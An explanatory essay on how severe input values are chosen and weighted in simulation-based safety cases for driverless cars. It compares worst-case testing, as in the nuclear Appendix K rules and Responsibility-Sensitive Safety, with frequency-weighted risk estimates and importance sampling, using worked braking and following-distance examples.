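# Severe input values in simulation-based safety cases

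## How a computer simulation becomes evidence of safety

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and oil and gas installations. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the first worldwide rules for fully driverless vehicles, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, also take a safety-case approach. Much of the evidence for a driverless vehicle comes from computer simulation. Before a simulation can run, someone must decide how fast the car is going, how slippery the road is and how late the pedestrian comes into view. Analysts often deliberately choose severe values. A system that passes at ordinary values may fail at severe ones, and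 engineers disagree about how much that failure should count.

The British nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI models. The method spread to other industries because of severe industrial accidents and the laws that followed them, according to the B. John Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences' *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023).

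A safety case has three parts. The claim is a statement about the system, such as "this car does not cause avoidable crashes in the area where it operates". The evidence is whatever the developer has measured, calculated or observed. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Such a claim is too broad to test directly, so engineers keep splitting it into smaller claims until each is small enough for some piece of evidence to support. They usually draw the result as a tree. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw it, has separate boxes for the assumptions on which a claim depends.

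*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) builds such a tree for the part of a driverless car that recognises objects around it. The top claim sets an upper limit on the probability that a recognition error leads to a crash. Below it is one claim per hazard, for instance that the car, waiting to turn left, fails to notice an oncoming vehicle. Each hazard claim depends on how often the dangerous situation arises, how often the component makes the relevant run of errors, and how often a crash follows. At the bottom are error rates that engineers can estimate by testing. Each claim above the bottom level follows deductively from those below it. Only the estimates at the bottom require generalising, from a limited set of tests to everything the component will meet on the road. The tree also explicitly assumes that every other part of the car works as designed.

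Simulation results also enter a safety case at the bottom, and relying on them requires the same leap. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes two forms for these results. One is a test matrix, which lists every test for a given requirement and marks each as a pass or a fail. The other is a risk estimate. For each situation the car may meet, the analyst multiplies how often it occurs by the probability of a crash and by the harm the crash would do, then adds up the products. A severe input value can by itself turn a pass into a fail in the matrix, but its effect on the risk estimate also depends on how common the value is.

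### Why developers simulate

Serious crashes are so rare per mile that a developer can hardly measure their rate by test driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If R is their chance of completing one mile without a death, then n test miles without a death give a confidence of 1 − Rⁿ that the test cars' death rate is no worse. Reaching 95 per cent confidence takes 275 million miles without a death, which a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover. To estimate a death rate close to the human one to within 20 per cent, the same fleet would need 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Google's 55 test cars had by then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous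 mode.

The argument applies much less to minor harm than to deaths. Kalra and Paddock put the distance needed for injuries and for crashes of all kinds at a few million miles, again provided that none happened on the way. But deaths are what a safety case most needs to address. Ten years later, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) still gives the mileage problem as a reason for simulating. It adds that a software change can make earlier evidence out of date, and that a road test exposes other people to the failures it is meant to find. A simulator can repeat a dangerous event, such as a child running out from behind a van, ten thousand times without hurting anyone.

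The drawback is that every part of a simulated test is a model, including the road, the traffic, the sensors and the tyres. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulation and what happens in the corresponding physical situation. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways in which it can make a test result wrong. Failures that would happen on the road do not appear if the simulated conditions are easier than the real ones, which gives false confidence. A simulator that is too demanding, or just wrong, gives false alarms, and engineers spend time repairing faults that the car does not have.

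Regulators have responded by allowing simulation, but not on its own. The original text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows simulation in approval testing but also requires the approval authority to carry out or witness physical tests. The draft of the UN rules required manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Similarly, participants in the workshop behind the Garrick Institute's proceedings accepted simulation as a starting point for emergencies and other rare situations with no road data, but wanted formal validation to keep relying on real-world data.

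### Inputs, scenarios and validation

An input is any value or case that the analyst must supply to a simulation, such as a speed or a whole recorded crash to replay. Some inputs are easy to measure. Engineers cannot observe others directly, such as a coefficient in a tyre model, so they infer them by adjusting the model until it fits recorded data. The nominal value of an input is its typical or best-estimate value.

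A scenario describes the road, the weather, the other road users and what they do over a short period. One scenario can contain many inputs, and each can take many values. For example, a pedestrian can cross the same street on dry or wet asphalt, walking slowly or running. The European regulation sorts scenarios into nominal ones, which are foreseeable and uncritical, and critical ones, which include conditions of "exceptionally low probability" and lead to emergency operation. That definition of "critical" combines severity with rarity, but some conditions that put a car under strain, such as heavy rain, are common in many places.

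Validation compares a simulation's results with measurements from the physical world, always for a particular purpose. The European Commission defines it by how accurately a model represents the world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the tool", and it wants the assessment to set an envelope, the limits within which the tool may support an approval. A braking model that matches test-track measurements on dry asphalt has not been validated for ice. Op den Camp and de Gelder say that test results have value in a safety case only if the methods and tools behind them, including those that select the scenarios, have been validated.

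The manufacturer chooses the input values for its own simulations. The approval authority chooses combinations of values for the approval tests, though the law already sets some values. For example, in the European track tests, one pedestrian dummy crosses at 5 km/h and one dummy cyclist at 15 km/h, and a vehicle ahead of the car under test brakes at 6 m/s² or harder.

### One pedestrian, four runs

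An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver under set conditions. A car with an ADS is travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) on a straight, level road when its sensors first detect a pedestrian standing in its path 15 m ahead. The analyst still has to supply the response time t, in seconds, from first detection until the brakes act, and the deceleration a, in m/s², that the brakes and road surface allow.

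During the response time the car covers 10t metres at full speed. Braking from 10 m/s to a standstill then takes another 100/(2a) metres. The car therefore stops in time if

10t + 100/(2a) ≤ 15.

If the sum is larger, the car has only 15 − 10t metres in which to slow down, and it reaches the pedestrian at a speed of

√(100 − 2a(15 − 10t)) m/s.

(For response times above 1.5 s the car arrives before it has begun to brake, at the full 10 m/s.)

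Suppose the nominal response time is 0.5 s and the nominal braking deceleration is 7 m/s². Suppose also that a wet road cuts the deceleration to 4 m/s², and that the response sometimes takes 1.0 s, perhaps because low sun makes the figure hard to recognise.

| Run | t (s) | a (m/s²) | Distance needed (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal values | 0.5 | 7 | 12.1 | Stops 2.9 m short |
| Wet road | 0.5 | 4 | 17.5 | Impact at 4.5 m/s |
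| Slow response | 1.0 | 7 | 17.1 | Impact at 5.5 m/s |
| Wet road and slow response | 1.0 | 4 | 22.5 | Impact at 7.7 m/s |

The software is the same in all four runs and the verdict is not. A developer who ran only the top row could write, truthfully, that the car stops for the pedestrian. A critic who ran only the bottom row could write, just as truthfully, that it hits the pedestrian at 28 km/h. Neither statement is much use to a reader who does not know the values of t and a, and this is where the assumption boxes in the tree earn their place. A claim that the car stops for a pedestrian 15 m ahead is wider than its evidence if the evidence is one run on a dry road. (Somewhere between 7 and 4 m/s² lies a tipping value, at which the verdict changes from safe to unsafe.)

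The two middle rows also show that which case is worse depends on what the analyst measures. The car on the wet road needs a longer distance to stop than the car with the slow response, but it hits the pedestrian at a lower speed. This is because it has braked for 10 m before impact, while the slow-responding car has braked for only 5 m.

### Severe inputs, severe cases, severe outcomes

A severity-selected input is an input value or case that an analyst chose because it should make the outcome worse. "Severe" describes the input, though it is easily taken to describe the outcome. Severe inputs can still produce no harm. In the braking formula, a car on a wet road with a slow response needs 22.5 m to stop, so it stops in time if the pedestrian is 25 m away instead of 15 m.

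Two moderately severe values can also cause a collision together when neither does alone. A response time of 0.75 s and braking of 5.5 m/s² are each halfway between the nominal and severe values. With either of these and the other input at its nominal value, the car still stops within 15 m. With both, it hits the pedestrian at 4.2 m/s, almost as fast as on the fully wet road. An analyst who checked the inputs one at a time would therefore have accepted both values.

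Analysts select for severity in two ways, which draw different objections. One is to choose a severe value for an input, as in the wet-road run, which used 4 m/s² instead of 7 m/s². A reviewer can see that number, change it and run the simulation again. The natural objection is that the value is unrealistic, or that two severe values rarely occur together.

The alternative is to choose severe cases from a collection. An analyst who has records of a thousand crashes might simulate only those in which somebody died, replacing the human driver with the ADS. These cases are realistic, because their speed, light and road surface actually occurred together, but a critic can object that they are not typical of the driving the car will do. The selection is also harder to undo, because it does not appear as a single number in the simulation, and a reviewer who wants to know what the other crashes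 would have shown needs access to the whole collection. The deaths also occurred with a human driving, so a case that was fatal then may be easy for the ADS.

Testers have to select scenarios because the number of situations a car may meet is practically endless. Op den Camp and de Gelder note that testers often pick scenarios that are challenging for the system, and advise testing common ones as well. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle which of the four rows in the table should be the basis for judging whether the car is safe enough.

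Engineers, regulators and critics give four main answers:

- Test at the worst credible values, the most severe ones that the analyst accepts as realistic, because a system that passes there should also pass in milder conditions.
- Weight each value by how often it occurs on the road, because safety is a matter of how much harm the system does over all its driving.
- Put a computer model of a careful human driver through the same scenario, and hold a crash against the ADS only if that driver would have avoided it or made it less serious.
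- Trust the simulation only for inputs at which physical tests have shown it to be accurate, however mild or severe those inputs are.

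## The case for testing at the worst credible inputs

If a car stops in time for a pedestrian on a wet road after a slow response, it will also stop in time on a dry road after a quick one. The car in the earlier example stops in the wet, slow-response case when the pedestrian is 25 m away, so at that distance it would also stop with any quicker response or better grip. An analyst who is confident that real responses are never slower and real roads never more slippery can skip the other runs. The number of runs avoided grows quickly with the number of inputs. Five inputs with ten values each make 100,000 combinations, of which a worst-case tester runs one.

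The main attraction of testing at the worst credible inputs is that the tester doesn't need to know how often a wet road and a slow response coincide. A system that is safe at those values is safe there however often they occur. Good frequencies are hard to get for rare events, and they change when the car moves to a rainier city.

This argument assumes that harm never falls as the inputs become more severe. If every input in one run is at least as severe as the same input in another, the first run must do at least as much harm, a relation mathematicians call monotonic. The braking example meets this condition because a slower response or weaker braking always lengthens the distance needed, whatever the other value is. But that formula describes a car whose brakes come on after a fixed delay. A real ADS contains software that decides when to brake, and physics does not guarantee that the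 software will handle an easier situation at least as well as a harder one.

### A broken pipe in a nuclear reactor

The model case is a United States rule of 1974 on emergency cooling in nuclear power plants. A reactor core goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the products of fission keep decaying. If a large coolant pipe breaks, the water escapes, and emergency systems have to get new water to the fuel before its metal cladding becomes hot enough to turn brittle. Engineers call this a loss-of-coolant accident. Plant operators have to calculate how hot the cladding would get, and an appendix to the rule, Appendix K, prescribes the pessimistic assumptions for the calculation. In the version in force in August 2026, which eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* reproduces, they include the following:

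- The reactor has been running at 1.02 times its licensed power, with the power as unevenly spread through the core as its operating limits allow.
- The decaying fission products give off 1.2 times the heat in a draft industry standard of 1971, which the analyst must read at its values for a reactor that has run for ever.
- The hot cladding reacts with steam, and so produces still more heat, at the rate given by an equation from 1962, and the steam never runs short.
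- The most damaging single failure of the emergency equipment has also happened.
- In pressurised-water reactors, emergency water that enters while the escaping coolant can still sweep it past the core counts as lost.

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of the Regulatory Staff* (1973), the staff's closing argument at the hearings before the rule, makes the case for these choices. The staff knew that a real accident would probably be less severe than the calculated one. They put the decay heat above their own best estimate, said that the 1962 equation overpredicts the reaction at high temperatures, and expected some of the water counted as lost to stay in the vessel. They also applied the temperature limit of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) to the hottest fuel rod. In one manufacturer's calculation, when that rod reached the limit, almost 80 per cent of the rods never went above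 1,900°F.

The staff chose assumptions they believed to be wrong partly because the hearings took the accident as given and excluded the question of how likely it was. The other reason was that they couldn't predict how the accident would unfold. A break could have many sizes and positions, pumps might or might not run, and operators might open or close different valves. There were far too many combinations to examine, and the computer programs of the time couldn't predict any one of them accurately. The staff argued that accurate predictions were unnecessary because a safety verdict required only that the real accident turn out better than the calculation.

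This reasoning still involved frequencies to some extent. The staff described a calculation as suitably pessimistic if the chance of a real accident being worse than calculated was "acceptably low". They had no numbers for that chance, and the Commission was only then funding a study to estimate it.

In places, Appendix K requires analysts to search for the worst input value. They must examine a range of breaks, up to a complete severance of the largest pipe, rather than assume that the largest break is the worst. They must also try at least three values, between 0.6 and 1.0, for a coefficient that governs how fast coolant escapes, and go lower if the peak temperature appears to lie there. For the coolant pumps in pressurised-water reactors, they must assume locked impellers if that gives the highest temperature and freely turning ones if it does not. Most cooling evaluations still followed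 the appendix when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now regulates American reactors, amended it in 2000, although operators had been free to use realistic calculations instead since 1988.

### How much room to leave behind another car

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, applied similar reasoning to driving. They calculated that proving their target death rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of test driving. They instead proposed a set of mathematical rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car that follows the rules should never cause a crash, provided that other road users stay within stated limits.

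Testers have to limit worst-case tests to credible inputs because every car would fail a test at the worst physically possible ones. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, cannot avoid a collision if the car beside it swerves into it.

The simplest rule gives the gap that a car must leave to the one ahead in its lane. Both travel at speed v. The lead car brakes without warning at a rate b_lead until it stands still, which takes it v²/(2b_lead) metres. The car behind needs a response time ρ before it brakes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules, lets it do anything at all during that time, and the worst it can do is accelerate at its maximum rate a. It then covers vρ + ½aρ² metres and reaches a speed of v + aρ. Braking from that speed at a rate b_own takes another (v + aρ)²/(2b_own) metres. If the car behind brakes no harder than the lead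 car, it is the faster of the two until it stops, so the gap keeps closing until then. The gap at the start must therefore be at least the difference between the two cars' distances:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b_own) − v²/(2b_lead).

If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and the car behind accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time, it covers 12.75 m before it brakes. If it then brakes at 6 m/s² and the lead car at 8 m/s², their braking distances are 56.3 m and 39.1 m, and the gap must be at least 30.0 m. Other braking values give very different gaps.

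| Case | Own braking (m/s²) | Lead braking (m/s²) | Gap needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 6 | 8 | 30.0 |
| Lead car brakes harder | 6 | 10 | 37.8 |
| Own car brakes less hard | 4 | 8 | 58.2 |
| Both | 4 | 10 | 66.0 |

All four rows are worst-case calculations, but an ADS that keeps 40 m behind the car in front passes in two and fails in the other two. The rule guarantees safety only within the assumed values. More severe values also require a longer gap. At this speed, 30 m is 1.2 seconds of travel and 66 m is 2.6 seconds, which in dense traffic is long enough to encourage other drivers to cut in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid overly defensive driving because it would confuse human drivers and hold up traffic.

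They left the values to be settled in talks with regulators. The engineering association IEEE has since taken on part of that job with a standard, IEEE 2846-2022. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models. An assumption can be a bound on some quantity of motion, such as how hard the car in front may brake. Under the standard, behaviour belongs inside the bounds if it is "reasonably foreseeable". That is narrower than "possible", so the car does not have to plan for every conceivable manoeuvre.

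The working group behind the standard wanted a consensus across the industry, according to its own page, IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*. The standard excludes perception and prediction errors from its scope and does not guarantee that a compliant system will be safe. Developers set the numbers at a later step, using methods in a companion document (IEEE, 2024) for finding values that suit the situation and checking them against the safety model's output. The working group therefore decides which kinds of behaviour need a bound, and the developer has to find and defend the figure. In the following-distance rule, this applies to b_lead. The figure that changed the result most, b_own, describes the developer's own car, which the developer can test on a track.

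### Tests at the edge of what the car can do

Testers can also use worst-case reasoning to decide where to look for faults. In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tested four open-source driving programs in situations that a car could only just handle safely. The programs were Apollo, Autoware and the ones built into the simulators Carla and LGSVL.

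A car that must give way as it joins a main road approaches cautiously and at some point commits to going. The researchers assumed the worst about two other vehicles. The one arriving on the main road drives at the speed limit, and the one ahead, beyond the junction, is standing still. Going is safe if the arriving vehicle still has room to brake once the car has joined, and if the car can stop behind the vehicle ahead. Suppose the limit is 15 m/s, the arriving vehicle can brake at 5 m/s², and the car needs 3 s to reach the main road. The arriving vehicle travels 45 m in that time and needs another 22.5 m to stop, so it has to be at least 67.5 m away at the start. At exactly 67.5 m the car can go with no margin, and if the vehicle is any closer, the car should wait.

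Every test has a safe course of action, so a crash counts against the program. This answers the common complaint that nobody could have passed a severe test. The four programs crashed, broke traffic rules and suffered software failures. The accidents happened mainly because programs overestimated what the car could do as it switched from approaching to crossing. Some programs also waited when they could safely have gone, which is more a nuisance than a danger.

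Li and colleagues argue that random simulation would have had trouble finding these faults, because they appear only at finely tuned combinations of position and speed. A rough calculation supports this: if a random generator picked the distances to the arriving vehicle and the vehicle ahead evenly between 0 and 200 m, it would come within a metre of both critical values about once in 10,000 runs. This matters less if failures occur across a wider band around the critical point.

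A year later, the same group compared two test methods directly in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025). The group tested InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, each of which uses a single AI system, instead of a chain of separate modules, to go from sensor data to driving. In the critical configurations, these programs had accidents, broke traffic rules, took unintended routes and left the road. The group also ran them through the Carla Leaderboard, a benchmark that scores driving over a broad mix of situations. The benchmark was poor at exposing the hazards that the critical tests had found, and it did not separate crashes that the program could have avoided from those that no driver could. This is better evidence than the 2024 argument about random simulation, because the same programs faced both methods. However,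 all eight programs are open software that the group tested in simulators, so the results give no crash rate for driverless cars in service.

The tests also expose a weakness in assuming that a program that passes a severe test will pass a milder one. Li and colleagues call one test more critical than another if a safe course of action in the first implies that there is one in the second. This definition concerns only what the car could do, so the tester must also assume that the program will use the extra room in the milder test sensibly. In the 2024 tests, some programs did not.

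### Pessimism compounds

Critics object that combining severe values produces scenarios that hardly ever occur. Suppose an analyst sets each of five independent inputs at its 95th percentile, the value that real conditions exceed 5 per cent of the time. The probability that real conditions exceed all five at once is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If a car fails such a test, its developer may spend heavily on a case that will almost never occur, or make the car drive so cautiously that it creates a different hazard.

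Some combinations of severe values are impossible. The staff of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission admitted that their own rule combined the most unfavourable stored heat in the fuel with the most unfavourable decay heat, although the two cannot occur at the same time. The last row of the following-distance table may have the same fault. If the car behind can brake at only 4 m/s² because the road is wet, the car in front can't brake at 10 m/s² on the same road.

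Defenders of worst-case testing can fairly reply that an outcome worse than calculated is more likely than 3 in 10 million. That figure is the chance that all five inputs are worse than assumed, but one input far beyond its assumed value can be enough to make the outcome worse than calculated, even if the others are ordinary. If harm were the sum of five independent, equally variable inputs, each following a bell curve, it would exceed the calculated value about once in 8,500 cases, which is several hundred times as often. Inputs are also often correlated. Rain, for example, makes the road slippery and pedestrians harder to see. If all five inputs always rose and fell together, the chance of exceeding all the assumed values would be 1 in 20, the same as for any one of them.

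Several margins together can also cover mistakes that nobody knows about. Appendix K originally listed a formula for heat flow from the fuel to the coolant as acceptable, but later research showed that it overstates the cooling in some conditions. The NRC let plants keep using the formula in calculations it had already approved, because comparisons with realistic computer models showed that those calculations were still very pessimistic overall (Federal Register, 1988). A calculation that used the best estimate for every input would have had no such margin to offset the error.

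This is a good argument for having some margin, but it doesn't show how much is enough. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission staff told the hearings that the individual margins do not add up to the total margin, and that one can judge the total only against a realistic calculation. So a tester who wants to know how cautious a worst-case test is also needs to run the simulation at nominal values.

### Who decides what is credible

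Deciding which input values are credible is harder to defend than the arithmetic. Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke (2020), in *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development*, say that constructing a worst case under the standard for faults in car electronics relies on the analyst's judgement about which values to choose. They also quote an earlier warning that stricter hazard ratings cost manufacturers more, which gives manufacturers a reason to rate hazards lower. A manufacturer whose car fails when the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² has a similar reason to decide that 8 m/s² is the worst credible value.

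Regulators' numbers can be just as hard to trace. *Comments on Proposed Rulemaking on Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models*, by the American nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, quotes the NRC as saying that the record of the 1974 rule does not appear to document why the power margin was 2 per cent.

The later history of that margin is also the best reply to the objection, because it shows that a stated bound can be revised in light of evidence when the reason for it is also stated. The original rule didn't justify the size of the margin, but it did give a reason for having one, which NRC (1999) quotes as "to allow for such uncertainties as instrumentation error". Anyone who disagreed with the number therefore knew what they had to disprove. Makers of flow-measuring systems took an interest, and the amended rule lets a plant assume less than 1.02 times its licensed power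 if it shows that the lower figure still covers the error in its instruments.

The first choice of limit is still a judgement, even when it is made openly, and it depends partly on how often events occur. Both "reasonably foreseeable" and "credible" exclude events that someone considers too rare to count. Whoever sets the limit at 8 m/s² instead of 10 has roughly estimated how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², usually without writing the estimate down.

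## The case for weighting inputs by how often they occur

If safety is a matter of risk, an analyst should specify how often each input value occurs and use those frequencies in the calculation. A simulated crash on a wet road after a slow response then counts in proportion to how often wet roads and slow responses occur together. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021) express a safety target as a small limit, fixed in advance, on the expected harm per unit of distance or time. They add that expected harm can be observed later in collisions, insurance claims and lawsuits.

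Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 is severe. The ADS fails in 10 per cent of the severe encounters and in 0.001 per cent of the rest. Over a million encounters, this gives:

| Encounters | Number | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Ordinary | 999,900 | 0.001% | 10 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.002% | 20 |

The total risk is 2 failures in 100,000 encounters, and half of it comes from ordinary encounters, which a severe-only tester never runs. Repairing every severe failure would therefore only halve the risk. The tester would still reasonably send engineers to work on the severe cases, because the failure rate there is 10,000 times as high. Halving the ordinary failure rate would reduce the risk as much as halving the severe one, but a severe-only test would not detect the drop in ordinary failures.

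The frequencies matter as much as the failure rates. If severe encounters are three times as common as assumed, they cause 30 failures per million instead of 10, and the total doubles although the software is the same. (The table counts every failure equally. If each severe failure did five times the harm of an ordinary one, severe encounters would account for five-sixths of the harm.)

Real driving software sometimes fails in easy situations. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of the open-source Autoware program, in simulation. In one case they classed as low-risk, a pedestrian crossed the road 14.7 m ahead. The program braked late, never harder than 2.5 m/s², and the car hit the pedestrian. They also cite a study in which over 90 per cent of automated vehicles'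 crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Nearly all driving is ordinary, so a low failure rate there can still produce most of the crashes, even if ordinary driving is no more dangerous per mile than other driving.

BMW used risk sums of this kind for its first system that lets the driver look away from the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, explain the method with invented numbers. In their example, where something partly blocks the car's lane, they draw 100,000 combinations of inputs at random from estimated distributions. The simulation gives a probability of 5.6 in 100,000 that someone suffers more than the lightest of three levels of injury. The situation arises once in 50 hours of driving, so the injury rate is 1.1 per million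 hours. This is roughly ten times what the safety target allows, so the designers have to reduce the risk further.

### Fifty-nine runs

The American nuclear regulator moved in this direction in 1988. Its amended rule lets a plant operator replace the pessimistic assumptions of Appendix K with a best-estimate calculation, which describes a loss-of-coolant accident as realistically as possible. To use this option, the analyst must compare the model with experiments, estimate the uncertainty in both the model and its inputs, and show that the fuel cladding very probably stays below the temperature limit. The regulator's guidance accepts a probability of 95 per cent.

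One way to show this is to give every uncertain input a distribution, draw a value for each at random, run the simulation, and repeat. The number of runs needed follows from a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941. Call T the temperature that 95 per cent of runs would stay below. A single run stays below T with probability 0.95, and n independent runs all stay below it with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.051 for 58 runs and 0.048 for 59. So with 59 runs, the analyst can be more than 95 per cent confident that the hottest one reached or exceeded T. If that run stayed under the limit, the analyst can be equally confident that T is under the limit, and therefore that at least 95 per cent of the accidents the inputs describe would stay under it too.

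The method needs 59 random runs regardless of the number of inputs, so 59 are enough for the five inputs with ten values each that made 100,000 combinations, and would be enough for fifty inputs. Unlike a single worst-case run, the method does not rely on harm rising steadily with severity. It does require the analyst to have the distributions right.

Fifty-nine runs also leave open the possibility that up to 5 per cent of accidents exceed the limit. A nuclear regulator can tolerate this because the broken pipe is itself a rare event. If such a break happened once in 10,000 years of operation, accidents would exceed the limit at most once in 200,000 years. But a driverless car has encounters all day, and 59 random ones without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of 5 per cent, which is 2,500 times the total in the table. A tester would need about 150,000 encounters without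 a failure to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is no higher than 2 in 100,000.

### Simulating severe cases more often than they occur

Estimating a rare failure rate takes even longer than showing that it is below a limit. Random counts typically vary by about their square root, so a tester needs about 30 failures to get within 30 per cent of the true rate at 90 per cent confidence. For the car in the table, that means 1.5 million random encounters.

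Importance sampling is a way of getting there with fewer runs. The tester simulates severe inputs far more often than they occur and afterwards corrects for having done so:

1. Estimate the true probability p of each input value on the road.
2. Choose a sampling probability q for each value, higher than p for the severe ones.
3. Draw inputs according to q and run the simulation.
4. Multiply each failure by p/q for the inputs that produced it.
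5. Add up the weighted failures and divide by the number of runs, including those in which nothing went wrong.

Suppose the tester runs 20,000 encounters with the car in the table and makes half of them severe. A severe failure gets the weight 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and an ordinary failure gets 0.9999/0.5, or about 2. The 10,000 severe runs produce about 1,000 failures, which count as 0.2 after weighting. The 10,000 ordinary runs produce 0.1 failures on average, which also count as 0.2. Dividing the total of 0.4 by 20,000 gives the correct failure rate, 2 in 100,000.

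Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased because it is right on average, but here any single estimate is almost always wrong. About nine times in ten, no ordinary failure turns up and the estimate is 1 in 100,000, half the true risk. About one time in ten, a single ordinary failure raises it to 11 in 100,000. Oversampling makes the severe half of the risk easy to measure, since about 270 severe runs are enough, but the ordinary half is as hard to measure as before. Estimating the total to within 30 per cent still takes about 750,000 ordinary runs.

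The saving is much larger when the tester can say where the failures lie. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, a 2026 paper, gives a car-following example in which collisions come only from a small region near the edge of the starting conditions that a braking model had marked as safe. Ten times as many runs reduced the uncertainty roughly tenfold. Plain random sampling would have needed a hundred times as many runs for the same reduction.

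The correction can't account for inputs that the tester leaves out altogether. For the estimate to be unbiased, q must be above zero wherever a failure is possible. A severe-only test sets q to zero for every ordinary encounter, so the estimate omits any failures in those encounters, however the runs are weighted.

### Teaching the traffic to be dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole stretches of traffic. They built a model of natural traffic from recordings of human drivers. Then they trained a neural network to decide when, and with what probability, a vehicle near the car under test should make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The rest of the time, the vehicles behaved as in natural traffic. A run's weight is the probability of all its manoeuvres under the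 natural traffic model divided by their probability under the network.

In the basic experiment, a simulated automated car drove 400 m along a two-lane highway. The group ran this about 234 million times in natural traffic, where the car crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million runs. In 3.15 million runs with the trained traffic, the raw crash rate was 3.21 per thousand, about 20,000 times as high. That rate would be very misleading if quoted without its weights. With the weights, the rates for each type of crash agreed with those from natural traffic to within the precision of the estimates. Estimating the crash rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million runs in natural traffic and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic.

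The group also tested a real car running Autoware on two closed tracks, surrounded by virtual vehicles. They reached the same precision after 156 runs on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. With natural traffic, each track would have taken more than 20 million runs.

The simulated comparison is good evidence that the weighting works, because the group ran both sides of it. In the track comparison, one side is a calculation because nobody could drive 20 million runs. Both kinds of simulated traffic came from the same model of natural driving, so their agreement is not evidence that the model is accurate. The study varied the other vehicles and the road layout but left out conditions such as weather.

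Liu and colleagues, from the same Michigan group, later compared their traffic model with real crash records. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan data. From about 3,500 simulated laps of the university's test town, the team then estimated that Autoware.Universe crashes 3.01 times per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (2025), an earlier paper on the simulator, had reported 4.16 crashes per thousand miles and a ratio of about 2,000. The ratios differ more because of the human rate, which *TeraSim* put at 1.86 crashes per million miles, than because of the software's rate. Acceleration matters less for software that crashes this often, since about 10,000 miles of plain random simulation would measure its crash rate to within 30 per cent. Software that crashed at the human rate would need about 10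 million miles.

The method still depends on guessing which situations are dangerous. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) does this by multiplying how often a manoeuvre occurs by the chance that it causes a crash, using a model of human driving in place of the ADS. This works well if the ADS has trouble in the same situations as people. If it also fails where a human would cope easily, as the program that braked late for the pedestrian did, the test won't make those situations more common, and its estimate can be wrong in the same way as in the 20,000-run example.

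Other researchers have applied related methods to commercial software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes tests of an automated truck in which another vehicle merges into the truck's lane while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Plain random testing found no failures, but two accelerated methods did. Engineers can start repairing such failures immediately, but they also need the failures' weights to estimate risk. Outside driving, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of language-model outputs as rare as one in a billion.

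### When nobody knows the frequencies

Every weight depends on the input's true probability, and for rare severe inputs this is the number analysts know least well. In BMW's example, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 19 per cent either side of the estimated injury rate, but it covers only random sampling error in the simulation. If a blocked lane occurred three times every 50 hours instead of once, the injury rate would triple and lie far outside the interval.

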